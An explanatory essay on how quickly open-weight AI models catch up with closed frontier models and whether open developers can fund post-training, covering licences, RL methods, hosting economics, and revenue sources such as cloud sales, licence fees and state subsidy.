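# How fast frontier AI capabilities reach open-weight models, and who pays for post-training

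## Open-weight models, post-training and the question of who pays

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, stay on computers that their developers control, and customers use them through an app or a paid interface. The most capable models have generally been closed, with open-weight models reaching the same measured level some months later. The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks this gap on its page *Open-weight models*, reports an average lag of about four months in the first part of 2026.

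For a business, that delay is how long it must wait before it can run a model itself that does what the one it now rents can do. For a government worried about misuse, it is roughly how long a new capability is available only through services that someone can monitor, before it spreads to unmonitored machines.

Whether the delay stays short depends partly on money. A growing share of developers' improvements comes from post-training, the work done on a model after its initial, broadest round of training. Post-training is expensive, and a company that gives the result away may struggle to recover the cost.

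### Weights, and what a download permits

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. (Parameter means nearly the same thing, and developers state a model's size as its number of parameters.) Training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field by more than a hundred experts. When training stops, the result is a set of files containing the weights. The files of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, take up 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

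Anyone who has the files can run the model, study it, train it further on private data or remove its safeguards without telling the developer. The developer cannot take the files back. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* contrasts this with a hosted service, where the developer can still cut off a user, watch for abuse or update a safeguard.

Some models that anyone can download are too large to run at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, needs about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits, too much for a consumer machine, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* from the Chinese technology site ITHome. Amazon's Ergo is smaller, at 1.1 trillion parameters, but its most compressed version still needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors and its full-precision version needs sixteen,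 according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. People without that hardware can pay a hosting company, which runs open-weight models on its own computers and sells access to them.

A model's licence determines what a downloader may legally do with it. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helped build the Olmo models, sorts licences into permissive and custom ones. Permissive licences let people use, modify and resell a model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek's models carry one (MIT), as do Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss (Apache 2.0). Custom licences add conditions, some of which directly affect who earns money from a model. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets people run, fine-tune and sell the model, but a hosting company that takes in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months, counting its affiliates, must reach a separate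 agreement with Moonshot before it makes any commercial use of K3. The clause exempts firms that use the model internally or build it into a feature of their own product. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for the earlier Kimi K2 had no such clause; by Willison's account, it added only a requirement that very large products display the model's name. It is uncertain how much force these terms have. Lambert notes that courts have not tested much of this, and that the naming requirements have mostly not stuck.

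Open-source is a stricter term than open-weight. In Lambert's usage, an open-source model comes with its training data and code as well as its weights, so that others can repeat the training or change it. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, meets that standard. Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between, since Nvidia publishes much of the data but not all of it. The press and AI companies use the term more loosely. For example, Moonshot called Kimi K3 the first "open-source" model of its size (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*), but Lambert classifies the Kimi models as open-weight. The difference matters for post-training because a competitor who downloads the weights gets the benefit of the training, but usually not the data and tasks the developer used.

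### How developers make a current model

Developers first collect and clean text, then pretrain the model on it. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a passage, and the training program adjusts the weights according to how wrong the prediction was. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). Bengio and colleagues estimate that pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining gives the model a broad knowledge of language, facts and code. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has had little practice in doing what a user asks.

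Everything after that is post-training, which usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model requests paired with good answers and adjust its weights to make similar answers more likely. The model learns to follow instructions, and sometimes learns the practices of a specialized field such as radiology. Training typically goes over the examples only once or twice, so this stage needs little computing power. The expense is in the examples, which people have to write or select, although developers increasingly use other models to generate them.

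Many requests have no single right answer. Lambert's textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a user asking for an explanation of opportunity cost. A good reply is clear, accurate and complete, and no simple program can check for that. Developers therefore use reinforcement learning (RL) from preferences. They collect people's judgements of which answers are better and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The main model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This stage shapes how helpful and readable the replies are. It requires human judgements and computing power to generate and score the answers.

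For other tasks, a short program can replace the reward model. If the question asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, the program gives a score of 1 for a final answer of 77 and 0 for anything else. If it asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, the program runs the code and checks, for instance, that the tenth number is 55. This is RL on checkable tasks, which specialists call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each question several times, an RL algorithm adjusts the weights to make the high-scoring attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats over the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. The improvement carries over to questions the model has never seen, and to some other subjects. According to Lambert, the first models to succeed with this method were OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which both write out long reasoning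 before they answer.

Training a model for work that takes many steps, such as fixing a bug in a large program, requires more than a question and an answer key, so developers build RL environments, each a set of tasks with tools and an automatic scorer. *Kimi K2* describes a joint RL stage that trained the model on "real and synthetic environments". This kind of RL needs a steady supply of varied tasks with working scorers. It also needs a lot of computing, because the model has to generate every attempt itself, including the failures. The final training run of Olmo 3.1 Think, a fairly small model with 32 billion parameters, took nearly four weeks on 220 processors, or a little under 150,000 hours of processor time.

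In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake on which RL was only the cherry. Lambert now considers RL a part that the rest depends on. Bengio and colleagues likewise find that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. They also describe post-training as labour-intensive but only moderately compute-intensive, though the point about computing may be going out of date. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by taking K3 and spending far more computing on its post-training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot reports that the score on its own test of long coding tasks rose from about 56 to 61 per cent. It changed part of the model's architecture at the same time, so the RL may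 not account for all of the gain. Still, three months after K3, Moonshot had a better model to sell without having to start afresh.

Developers can also use distillation, a cheaper method that trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs an existing teacher, but it can pass on a teacher's abilities even when the teacher is closed.

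### Releases from 2023 to December 2026

Lambert's timeline of important open-weight models starts with Meta's LLaMA in February 2023, followed by Llama 2 that July and Llama 3 in April 2024. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI first showed o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model trained with large-scale RL on checkable tasks. Moonshot released Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, in July 2025.

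In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight models that were its first in more than five years, as Asianet Newsable reported in *OpenAI's AI Models To Be Available On Amazon's AWS For First Time*. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced the same day in *OpenAI open weight models available today on AWS* that it would offer both to its customers.

The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5 in February 2026 and has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, at first only through its own apps and paid interface. It promised in Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) to publish the weights by 27 July, and it met that date. Moonshot also sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. Sales through its interface began on 23 October and the weights followed on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos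 de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so for twelve days only Moonshot could offer the model. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. It is the first open-weight model Amazon has developed in-house, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, and its licence allows commercial use and redistribution within an acceptable-use policy.

Chinese companies currently dominate the field. *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (Anews, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Z.ai, and the phone maker Xiaomi also belongs in this group with its MiMo models. In the United States, Nvidia, Google, Meta and OpenAI have released weights too. *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (CNA) quotes an Amazon vice president as saying that no American company of Amazon's reputation was offering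 an open-weight model and that Amazon had decided to fill the gap, though OpenAI might dispute the first claim. By the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the strongest open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the strongest American one was Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind.

### The dispute

Suppose that two companies each spend 50 million dollars on RL and each gets a noticeably better model. Only the closed company can sell access to its model or license others to do so, and it can set a price that recovers the 50 million. The open company publishes its weights, so unless the licence forbids it, a hosting company can download them the same day and sell access to the model at a price that covers only the cost of running it. AWS sells access to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot alongside its own,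 Anews reports. The open company has created as much value as the closed one but may keep a smaller share of it as income.

Difficulty funding post-training may lead open-weight developers to spend less on it. Pretraining is also hard to fund, but developers now get a growing share of their gains from post-training, so underspending there would do increasing harm. The effect should show up in how far open-weight models lag the frontier, first in the skills that RL improves most, such as coding and long tasks with tools.

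The lag is imperfect evidence on this question because it measures models' capabilities, not developers' spending. An open developer that did little RL of its own could still keep pace by distilling from closed models. One that wanted to spend heavily could fall behind for lack of chips. A developer that decided open releases were no longer profitable might stop publishing its best weights, and the lag would then grow for a reason that has little to do with how much post-training it does.

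One position in the dispute is that developers who release their weights keep too little of the value that post-training creates, so they will spend less on it than closed developers and the lag will grow. One reply is that releasing weights is still profitable, through the developer's hosted service, licence terms or sales of other products, so open developers will keep spending. The other reply is that the original developer may spend little, but downstream developers, the firms that train an open-weight model further for their own products, will pay for the post-training instead.

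## The case that open developers have weak reasons to pay for post-training

No one seems to have published the full argument that giving weights away weakens the reasons to pay for post-training. Its steps come from several writers, most of whom were discussing open releases in general and mentioned RL only in passing.

RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) reports that Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, told analysts at the company's 2025 conference, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." He also observed that many open-weight models have no obvious economic model to sustain their development. Amazon released Ergo a year later, so it evidently found a reason to give a model away. But a free model can bring customers to Amazon's large cloud business, and a start-up like Moonshot has no such business.

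*Open Weight Durability*, a blog essay from September 2026, goes further, claiming to "all but guarantee" that open-weight models are not paying for themselves at any company that releases them. The essay cites no financial accounts, so this is an informed guess. It attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, the prestige of open work, lax regulation and the lead of OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, open releases will dwindle when those conditions change.

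Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, reaches a similar view by looking at costs. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, he wrote that training a relevant model is starting to cost billions of dollars rather than millions, and that openly releasing the strongest models competes for money and attention with products that could earn revenue now. He expects more companies to release small models that customers can adapt, and fewer to release anything near the frontier. A related Interconnects post, *What comes next with open models*, makes the point most directly: "Very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models."

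A company can lose money on open releases and still train its models well, at least until the money runs out. The case that open developers have weak reasons to pay for post-training therefore requires evidence that an extra dollar of training earns them less than it earns closed developers.

### Where the income goes

Hosting companies have no training costs to recover. In Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, written just after Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, Ben Thompson uses an example to show how price competition affects suppliers. Three suppliers of a commodity can produce a unit for 10, 15 and 20 dollars. If buyers want enough to need all three, the price settles at about 20 dollars. The first two suppliers make a profit, but the third only covers its running costs, so it cannot pay its fixed costs and eventually goes bankrupt. Training is a fixed cost, so a developer whose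 computers are no cheaper to run than those of the hosting companies could end up as the third supplier, selling every token at a price that covers chips and electricity but none of its spending on RL.

Thompson does not think the market worked this way in 2026, because computing was scarce, demand exceeded supply, and sellers could charge well above their costs. K3's pricing fits that account. On the day Moonshot published the model's weights, Willison saw seven providers already selling it through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of open and closed models. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, 3 dollars per million tokens of input and 15 dollars per million of output. Competition had not lowered the price, but it had split the customers among hosts, and Moonshot earns nothing from those who buy K3 elsewhere unless the host is large enough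 to need the separate agreement in the licence. Many other open-weight models sell for much less. Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing up*, counts dozens of companies that will run them, generally for under a tenth of what frontier models cost per token.

Some of these hosts are very large. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, an American hosting company, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day. That is twice the volume that OpenAI's paid interface handled at the end of March. The figure doesn't show how much Fireworks earns or how much it passes on to the developers of the models, but at that volume, each ten cents charged per million tokens would bring in 4 million dollars a day.

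The best-known revenue figures come from OpenRouter. Nagle (2025), in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*, reported that closed models had about 80 per cent of the usage there but 96 per cent of the revenue, because they cost six times as much on average as competing open models. The remaining 4 per cent is what customers paid for open models, whoever hosted them, so the developers of those models probably received less than that.

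These figures cover May to September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The working paper behind them, Nagle and Yue's (2025) *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, draws on just under 1 per cent of the market for running language models. That sample is unusual because OpenRouter's customers can switch models quickly and compare prices every day, as the investor Tunguz (2026) points out, whereas a company that has settled on Claude probably buys it from Anthropic directly. The closed share of revenue may therefore have been higher across the whole market.

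Usage on OpenRouter has since shifted towards open models. In July 2026 the five most used models of the week were all open-weight and all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Tunguz gives open-weight models 69.1 per cent of the tokens in one week of 2026, counting only tokens that he could assign to a named model. No matching revenue figure for 2026 has appeared. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* still gives open models 20 per cent of tokens and 4 per cent of revenue, citing Mozilla, but those appear to be the 2025 figures. If closed models still cost six times as much per token, open models' 69 per cent of tokens would bring in about 27 per cent of revenue; at ten times the price, they would bring in about 18 per cent. These estimates rest on assumed prices, but they are enough to show that closed models'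 96 per cent share of revenue should not be treated as current.

Even so, open models' share of the revenue is much smaller than their share of the work. One possible reason is that buyers place little value on the work these models do. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens from OpenRouter, finds that closed models do the high-value tasks while open models do large volumes of lower-value ones. It also finds that large price differences change demand only slightly. If the low value of the work is the main reason, an open developer might have cause to spend more on post-training, since a better model could win some of the high-value work.

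The other possible reason is that open models create plenty of value, but people other than their developers keep it. Nagle estimates that if open models disappeared, users would have to spend $350 million to $1.23 billion more than they do now. Users keep that money, and hosts keep whatever they make. The case for weak incentives depends on this second explanation. Both explanations are probably true to some degree, but we can't tell from the revenue split how much each contributes.

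### How a small share reduces spending

The developer's decision depends on the share kept, which is the part of the value created by a training investment that the investor receives as income. An invented example shows how strongly this share can affect spending.

Suppose that spending x million dollars on post-training creates 20√x million dollars of value. Spending 4 million then creates 40 million of value, but returns diminish, so four times the spending creates only twice the value. A developer that keeps a share s of the value receives 20s√x million and spends x million. It should keep spending until an extra dollar brings in only a dollar, which happens when 10s/√x = 1, or x = 100s². The table compares a closed developer that keeps 80 per cent of the value with an open one that keeps 20 per cent.

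| Share kept | Spending ($ million) | Value created ($ million) | Developer's income ($ million) | Profit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64 | 160 | 128 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 40 | 8 | 4 |

The open developer receives a quarter as large a share of the value as its rival and spends a sixteenth as much. Stopping at 4 million makes financial sense for it. If it matched its rival's 64 million, it would spend another 60 million and create another 120 million of value, but it would receive only 24 million of that and lose 36 million on the extra spending.

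The factor of sixteen comes from assuming that value grows with the square root of spending. If value grew with the logarithm of spending, a quarter of the share would mean a quarter of the spending. A smaller share means less spending under any curve of diminishing returns.

The argument matters more as post-training becomes more useful. If the value in the example doubles to 40√x, the closed developer spends 256 million and the open one 16 million. The ratio of their spending stays the same, but the difference grows from 60 million to 240 million.

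*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) sets out a formal economic model along the same lines. In it, a developer and a firm that fine-tunes the developer's AI model split the revenue from the finished product. The developer's share is δ(1 − ω), where ω measures openness from 0 to 1 and δ is the share it would get if its model were fully closed. It also gains εω in reputation. If δ is 0.6 and ε is 0.1, for example, a closed developer gets 60 per cent of the revenue, while a fully open one gets only a reputational gain worth a tenth as much as the revenue. An open developer's return therefore depends heavily on ε and any other indirect benefits of openness.

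*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) proves that if the open and closed strategies are worth the same to a developer at some level of its own model's quality, then the closed strategy is worth more just above that level and the open strategy is worth more just below it. Good post-training raises quality, so an open developer that invests heavily in it and succeeds may give itself a reason to stop being open. *Open Weight Durability* tentatively suggests the same, and expresses doubt that a Chinese company would publish the weights of a model that beat Claude and GPT.

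The invented example leaves out many factors, some of which favour the open developer. Free weights may reach many more users. If releasing them quadrupled the total value, a share of 0.2 would support the same 64 million of spending as a share of 0.8 without the release. A follower may also need to spend less to get the same result. Lambert suggested after K3's release that Chinese companies get by on much less capital partly because catching up is cheaper than inventing.

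The smooth curve is unrealistic too. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) describes adoption of open models as so concentrated that only the most successful models are adopted at all. A cheap, mediocre model then earns close to nothing, so the developer must either spend enough to lead the open field or drop out.

Start-ups also spend what investors will give them, which may be far more or far less than the example's ideal amount. Lambert predicted in *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026) that Chinese open-weight developers could run into funding trouble as early as late 2026, and that the effect would show in their models three to nine months later. Nobody seems to have measured the real shares, which the example sets at 0.8 and 0.2.

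### Why post-training more than pretraining

The argument so far applies to all training, because a host that downloads K3 also gets the pretraining for free. Further arguments apply specifically to post-training, and some are stronger than others.

The simplest argument is that a growing share of developers' gains comes from post-training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and more RL compute. Lambert expects the next gains to come from longer and more specialised tasks, in fields such as law and healthcare, where the material is not on the public web and is much harder to replicate.

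Post-training may also be easier to copy. Thompson argues that Chinese developers can use frontier models as teachers instead of building RL environments from scratch, and so improve quickly at much lower cost. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a frontier company makes an advance, and the others work out what it did, reproduce it and close the gap. A developer that expects this can let someone else pay first. Waiting is especially attractive to an open developer, which would have earned little from being first.

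Lambert questions how long copying will stay easy. In *What comes next with open models*, he writes that the most valuable parts for coding agents are the RL environments and their prompts, which a company can hide much more easily than its model's answers. If he is right, an open developer that waits will fall further behind.

Openness itself also saves developers money. Lambert (2026) notes in *How open model ecosystems compound* that most of the computing behind a leading model goes to research and development rather than the final training run. Where all the leading companies publish, as in China, each can skip experiments that another has already done. Lambert thinks this could keep these companies going for longer than outsiders expect.

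Data from real use is a stronger reason to single out post-training. When a programmer works with Claude Code or Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, the company can learn which attempts solved the problem and may be able to train on that feedback directly. Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate. Thompson makes the same point about data in general, saying that whoever runs the model collects the data and uses it for the next version. An open developer gives up much of this data, along with the revenue, when other companies run its model. Fireworks processes its 40 trillion tokens a day on its own computers, and the developers of those models learn nothing from that use unless someone shares the records. But some open developers have large products of their own. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions for a time because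 demand for K3 was so heavy.

Finally, Lambert's *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, in Interconnects, describes a surge of interest in fine-tuning models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-5 or Inkling Small (from the American start-up Thinking Machines) for particular tasks. A downstream firm that retrains a model to process insurance claims may overwrite some of the general behaviour that the original developer paid for, so the firm has little reason to pay for that behaviour.

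This seems the weakest step in the argument. The firms in Lambert's account start from finished models, presumably because they want the reasoning ability that comes from general post-training. He also reports that fewer developers now release base models, and that the skill of turning a base model into a general reasoning agent is becoming as opaque as large-scale pretraining became a few years ago. Few downstream firms could redo that part of the work. Overwriting probably changes surface behavior, such as tone, format and tool-use habits, and leaves most of the effects of the expensive RL in place.

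But open developers already pay for pretraining, which they give away just as completely. The revenue, investors or parent company that fund pretraining could fund RL too. A base model is also hard to sell without post-training, so a company that has paid for pretraining has good reason to pay for at least enough post-training to turn the model into a product. The developer also keeps its RL environments after releasing the weights, so it can sell an improved version while other companies are still hosting the old one, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro. The argument is therefore more convincing for the last and most expensive improvements than for post-training as a whole.

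### Spending on scores

If an open developer keeps more of the value from some kinds of post-training than from others, it should favour the kinds that earn it the most, most obviously work that raises published benchmark scores. Those scores appear on release day, when the press and investors are watching and the developer may be the only seller, as Moonshot was at first with K3.1 Pro. A fault that a customer finds in the third week of using a model affects sales when many hosts offer the same weights, so the developer probably keeps less of the value from preventing it.

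Suppose an open developer keeps half the value of work that raises published scores, and a tenth of the value of work that makes the model dependable over months of use. If both kinds of work follow the curve in the earlier example, the developer would spend $25 million on raising scores and $1 million on dependability. A closed developer also wants high scores, but it keeps earning money from customers who stay. Thompson notes that people tend to stick with whichever coding agent they start with, so Anthropic and OpenAI have more to gain from qualities that show only with use.

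Lambert comes close to this prediction in *My bets on open models*. He thinks Chinese open-weight developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than comparable American closed developers do, because their fundraising and adoption depend on the belief that they are keeping up with the frontier. He also finds closed models more robust and more generally useful than open models with similar scores. RL makes it fairly easy to target benchmarks because, as Cloutier and colleagues point out, a developer can build training environments that closely resemble a public benchmark's tasks.

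The evidence for the prediction is still mostly impressions. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, yet they prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. Lambert mentions many complaints that Alibaba trained Qwen 3.5 to do well on benchmarks, but adds that some of the model's odd behaviour may have come from errors in how Alibaba ran it.

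Unpublished tests are a better check because developers cannot train towards them. If the prediction is right, open models should trail closed models by more on these tests than on public benchmarks. That result would not be conclusive, because a developer that spent as much as it could afford on post-training could show the same pattern if it had copied a teacher model's answers or had few users to learn from.

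## The case that releasing weights still pays for post-training

Defenders of open releases mostly accept that hosting companies take some of the sales, but argue that the developer earns money in other ways, and earns more when its model is better. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model" and names companies that use free models to help sell chips, cloud computing or consulting. Start-ups such as Z.ai have no such business, so they sell access to their own models.

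In the earlier example, an open developer that kept 20 per cent of the value spent 4 million dollars on post-training. Suppose it also sells cloud computing, and each dollar of value the model creates brings in another 40 cents from those sales. Its share rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the most profitable level of spending rises to 36 million (100 × 0.6²). The model now creates 120 million of value, of which the developer receives 72 million: 24 million from the model itself and 48 million from the cloud business. Its closed rival, with a share of 0.8, still spends 64 million, so the gap in spending narrows from 60 million to 28 million. Someone who looked only at the model's own sales would see 24 million of income against 36 million of spending and might wrongly conclude that the company was wasting its money.

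This works only if the extra income depends on how good the model is. If the developer received 48 million whatever it released, it could afford to spend 36 million on post-training. But raising its spending from 4 million to 36 million would add 32 million in costs and only 16 million in income, so it would do better to spend 4 million and keep the rest.

Returns beyond the immediate sale seem to matter. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) fitted an economic model to data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Developers in it choose how open to be, and other firms choose which developer's AI model to build on. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so developers must expect to gain later. That conclusion assumes that developers judge the benefits correctly, because a company that released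 its weights out of misplaced optimism would look the same in the data.

### Selling access to one's own model

Z.ai provides the best evidence that customers will pay a developer for a model they could get elsewhere. Its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan (about $142 million), five times as much as a year earlier. Its platform and paid interface brought in 86.5 per cent of that. Between the start of the year and the results announcement, the number of tokens it served rose more than fortyfold and its average price per token roughly doubled, which is surprising given that other firms can host its weights.

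China Daily (2026) reported in April, when the price rise stood at 83 per cent, that a JP Morgan analyst took the increase as a sign that customers were paying for quality and reliability. The computing shortage that Thompson described would also push prices up, even if the model had not improved.

Z.ai attributes its revenue growth to better models. It says that every sharp increase in revenue came after its models had improved, and that post-training now offers the most room for improvement. Its example is GLM-5.3, which has the same architecture and number of parameters as GLM-5.2 but had another month of work on RL and environments. The company reports that the share of tasks the model completed in Z.ai's own coding evaluation rose by more than half. GLM-5.3 came out in August, after the period these accounts cover, so they don't include any revenue from that month of RL.

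Z.ai also argues that open weights help it improve its models, because wide distribution brings feedback from real tasks. But it presumably gets no feedback from people who run GLM on servers other than Z.ai's. For example, Florian Brand says in a July 2026 podcast (Lambert and Brand, *Open models recap*) that he uses GLM through an internal service at his employer, Prime Intellect.

Most of the revenue from Z.ai's paid interface also goes on the direct costs of providing it. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, was 24.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, up from about zero a year earlier. So if better post-training brings in another 100 dollars of sales, Z.ai has about 25 dollars to put towards the training.

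### Selling something else

Alibaba and Google both sell cloud computing, and RedMonk thinks they develop models partly to bring customers to it. Alibaba has attracted developers to its Qwen models. theCUBE Research cites reports of more than 151,000 repositories (shared collections of model files) derived from Qwen, with about 200 more appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. These counts don't measure how many of those developers rent computers from Alibaba, since AWS and others also run Qwen.

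This motive may favour small models over the most capable ones. Lambert says in the podcast that Qwen's small models have been excellent and its biggest ones less so, and he sees the small ones as a huge opportunity for Alibaba's cloud business. A developer choosing a small model to adapt will care about its post-training, but probably also about its price, its speed and how easy it is to retrain. Google can produce small open models fairly cheaply because, as RedMonk notes, it distils its open Gemma models from the closed Gemini. Sales of Gemini can pay for the hardest post-training, and Gemma gets some of the benefit.

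IBM's Granite models are small too, with 30 billion parameters or fewer. IBM offers them to companies that want to run a model on their own premises for a specific job, and it can then sell those companies software and consulting. Post-training that makes the model more dependable at a job like sorting invoices makes those sales easier. IBM has much less reason to pay for a model that can work on a large program for eight hours.

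Nvidia has a broader interest, because it sells chips to almost everyone. Axios describes its open Nemotron models as a bet that customisable AI will increase demand for its chips and software. Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, adds that Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because if a few companies came to dominate AI, they could develop their own chips and cut into its profits. The newsletter A Letter a Day goes further and argues that the profits closed developers make on their models are money not spent on chips. That seems too strong, because closed developers spend enormous sums on chips. Nvidia gains from an open model only to the extent that it leads to chip sales that would not otherwise have happened. It also gains when people use its chips to run models that other companies paid to train, such as DeepSeek and Kimi.

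The most commonly quoted figure for Nvidia's commitment is $26 billion. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap*, a financial filing showed that Nvidia would spend this amount on open-weight models over five years, and Nvidia executives confirmed the plans to WIRED. Nvidia's quarterly report for the period to 26 October 2025 (Nvidia, 2025) gives the same sum as the total of its agreements to rent cloud computing. Nvidia expected to use them for research and development and for DGX Cloud, its own cloud service, though some of the capacity may be reduced, terminated or sold to others. The passage does not mention open models. If this is the filing that WIRED used, as the matching sum suggests, then $26 billion is better read as an upper limit on the computing available for open models and Nvidia's other work than as a budget for open models.

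Nvidia could afford the full amount. The largest yearly payment in the schedule is $6 billion, or about six days of revenue for Nvidia, which took in $96.2 billion in a single quarter of 2026. Total cloud agreements had grown to $29 billion by that quarter, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2'26–FY'27 earnings*. Whether Nvidia will keep paying is less certain. Lambert argues in Interconnects that Nvidia's open models need to start producing returns within a few years comparable to what Anthropic and OpenAI earn from selling access, and he thinks they will probably fall short.

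Meta could also profit by taking income from its rivals. Lambert thinks releasing the weights of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 would severely slow revenue growth at Anthropic and OpenAI. Better post-training would lead more customers to switch, which gives Meta a reason to do it well. Meta's very profitable advertising business can pay for the training, though advertising income alone gives Meta no reason to spend money on it.

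### Reputation, investors and the state

Openness can also make a company better known, which may help it hire. Brand visited Chinese developers and got the impression that their teams were two or three hundred people in their mid-twenties who all wanted to make one model really good. People like that might well prefer an employer that publishes its work. But the direct saving is probably small. MiniMax, which had 568 employees in June 2026, paid them $68.9 million over six months. If its reputation for openness let it pay everyone 10 per cent less, it would save about $7 million, compared with the $297 million it spent on research and development. Openness would make a real difference only if it also attracted much better researchers.

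Fundraising involves far larger sums. A strong open release lets investors test for themselves what a little-known company can do. That gives the company a reason to pay for post-training, at least the kind with quickly visible results. But investors are buying a share of future profits, and those still have to come from customers, cloud sales or some other source. Fundraising can therefore cover post-training for years without showing whether it earns back its cost.

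The Chinese state may be more patient. RedMonk says China helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through vehicles such as its $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund. That is a large fund for companies of this size. Z.ai, for example, was spending about $630 million a year on research in the first half of 2026. Lambert says that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping committed directly to openness as a strategy, though without much detail. If the state gives more to companies with better models, its support works like a higher share in the example. A fixed subsidy gives a company no extra reason to improve its model, but it can still let a start-up do more post-training if it wants to and has run out of cash.

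### Licences and delayed weights

Open developers have also been finding ways to keep more of the income from the model itself. Willison noted that Moonshot's January 2026 licence for Kimi K2.5 still had the requirement to display the model's name. K3's clause on large hosting companies followed six months later. Brand says MiniMax has also made its licences increasingly restrictive. According to RedMonk, Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under the permissive Apache licence but restricted commercial use of the 2.4-trillion-parameter version. This lets Alibaba spread the small model widely while protecting its sales of the large one.

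Licence fees can be worth more than they look because the developer doesn't have to run the model for the customers who generate them. If a hosting company sells $100 million of access to K3 in a year and pays Moonshot a fifth of it, Moonshot receives $20 million. Moonshot would need about $81 million of sales to make the same gross profit by selling access itself at Z.ai's margin. Its fee income would also rise if better post-training led customers to use K3 more.

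The K3 clause exempts many of the people who benefit, though, and it may be hard to enforce. RedMonk points out that it is not settled whether copyright applies to model weights, and if it does not, a licence that relies on copyright may be worth little. Strict terms can also drive users away. A developer that raises its share of the value from 0.2 to 0.3 gains nothing if the value falls by a third. TheCUBE Research credits Qwen's popularity partly to its generally permissive licences, so Alibaba would risk that advantage if it tightened the terms on its small models too. Lambert regards licences that claim a share of revenue as experiments, and thinks a lot depends on whether they succeed.

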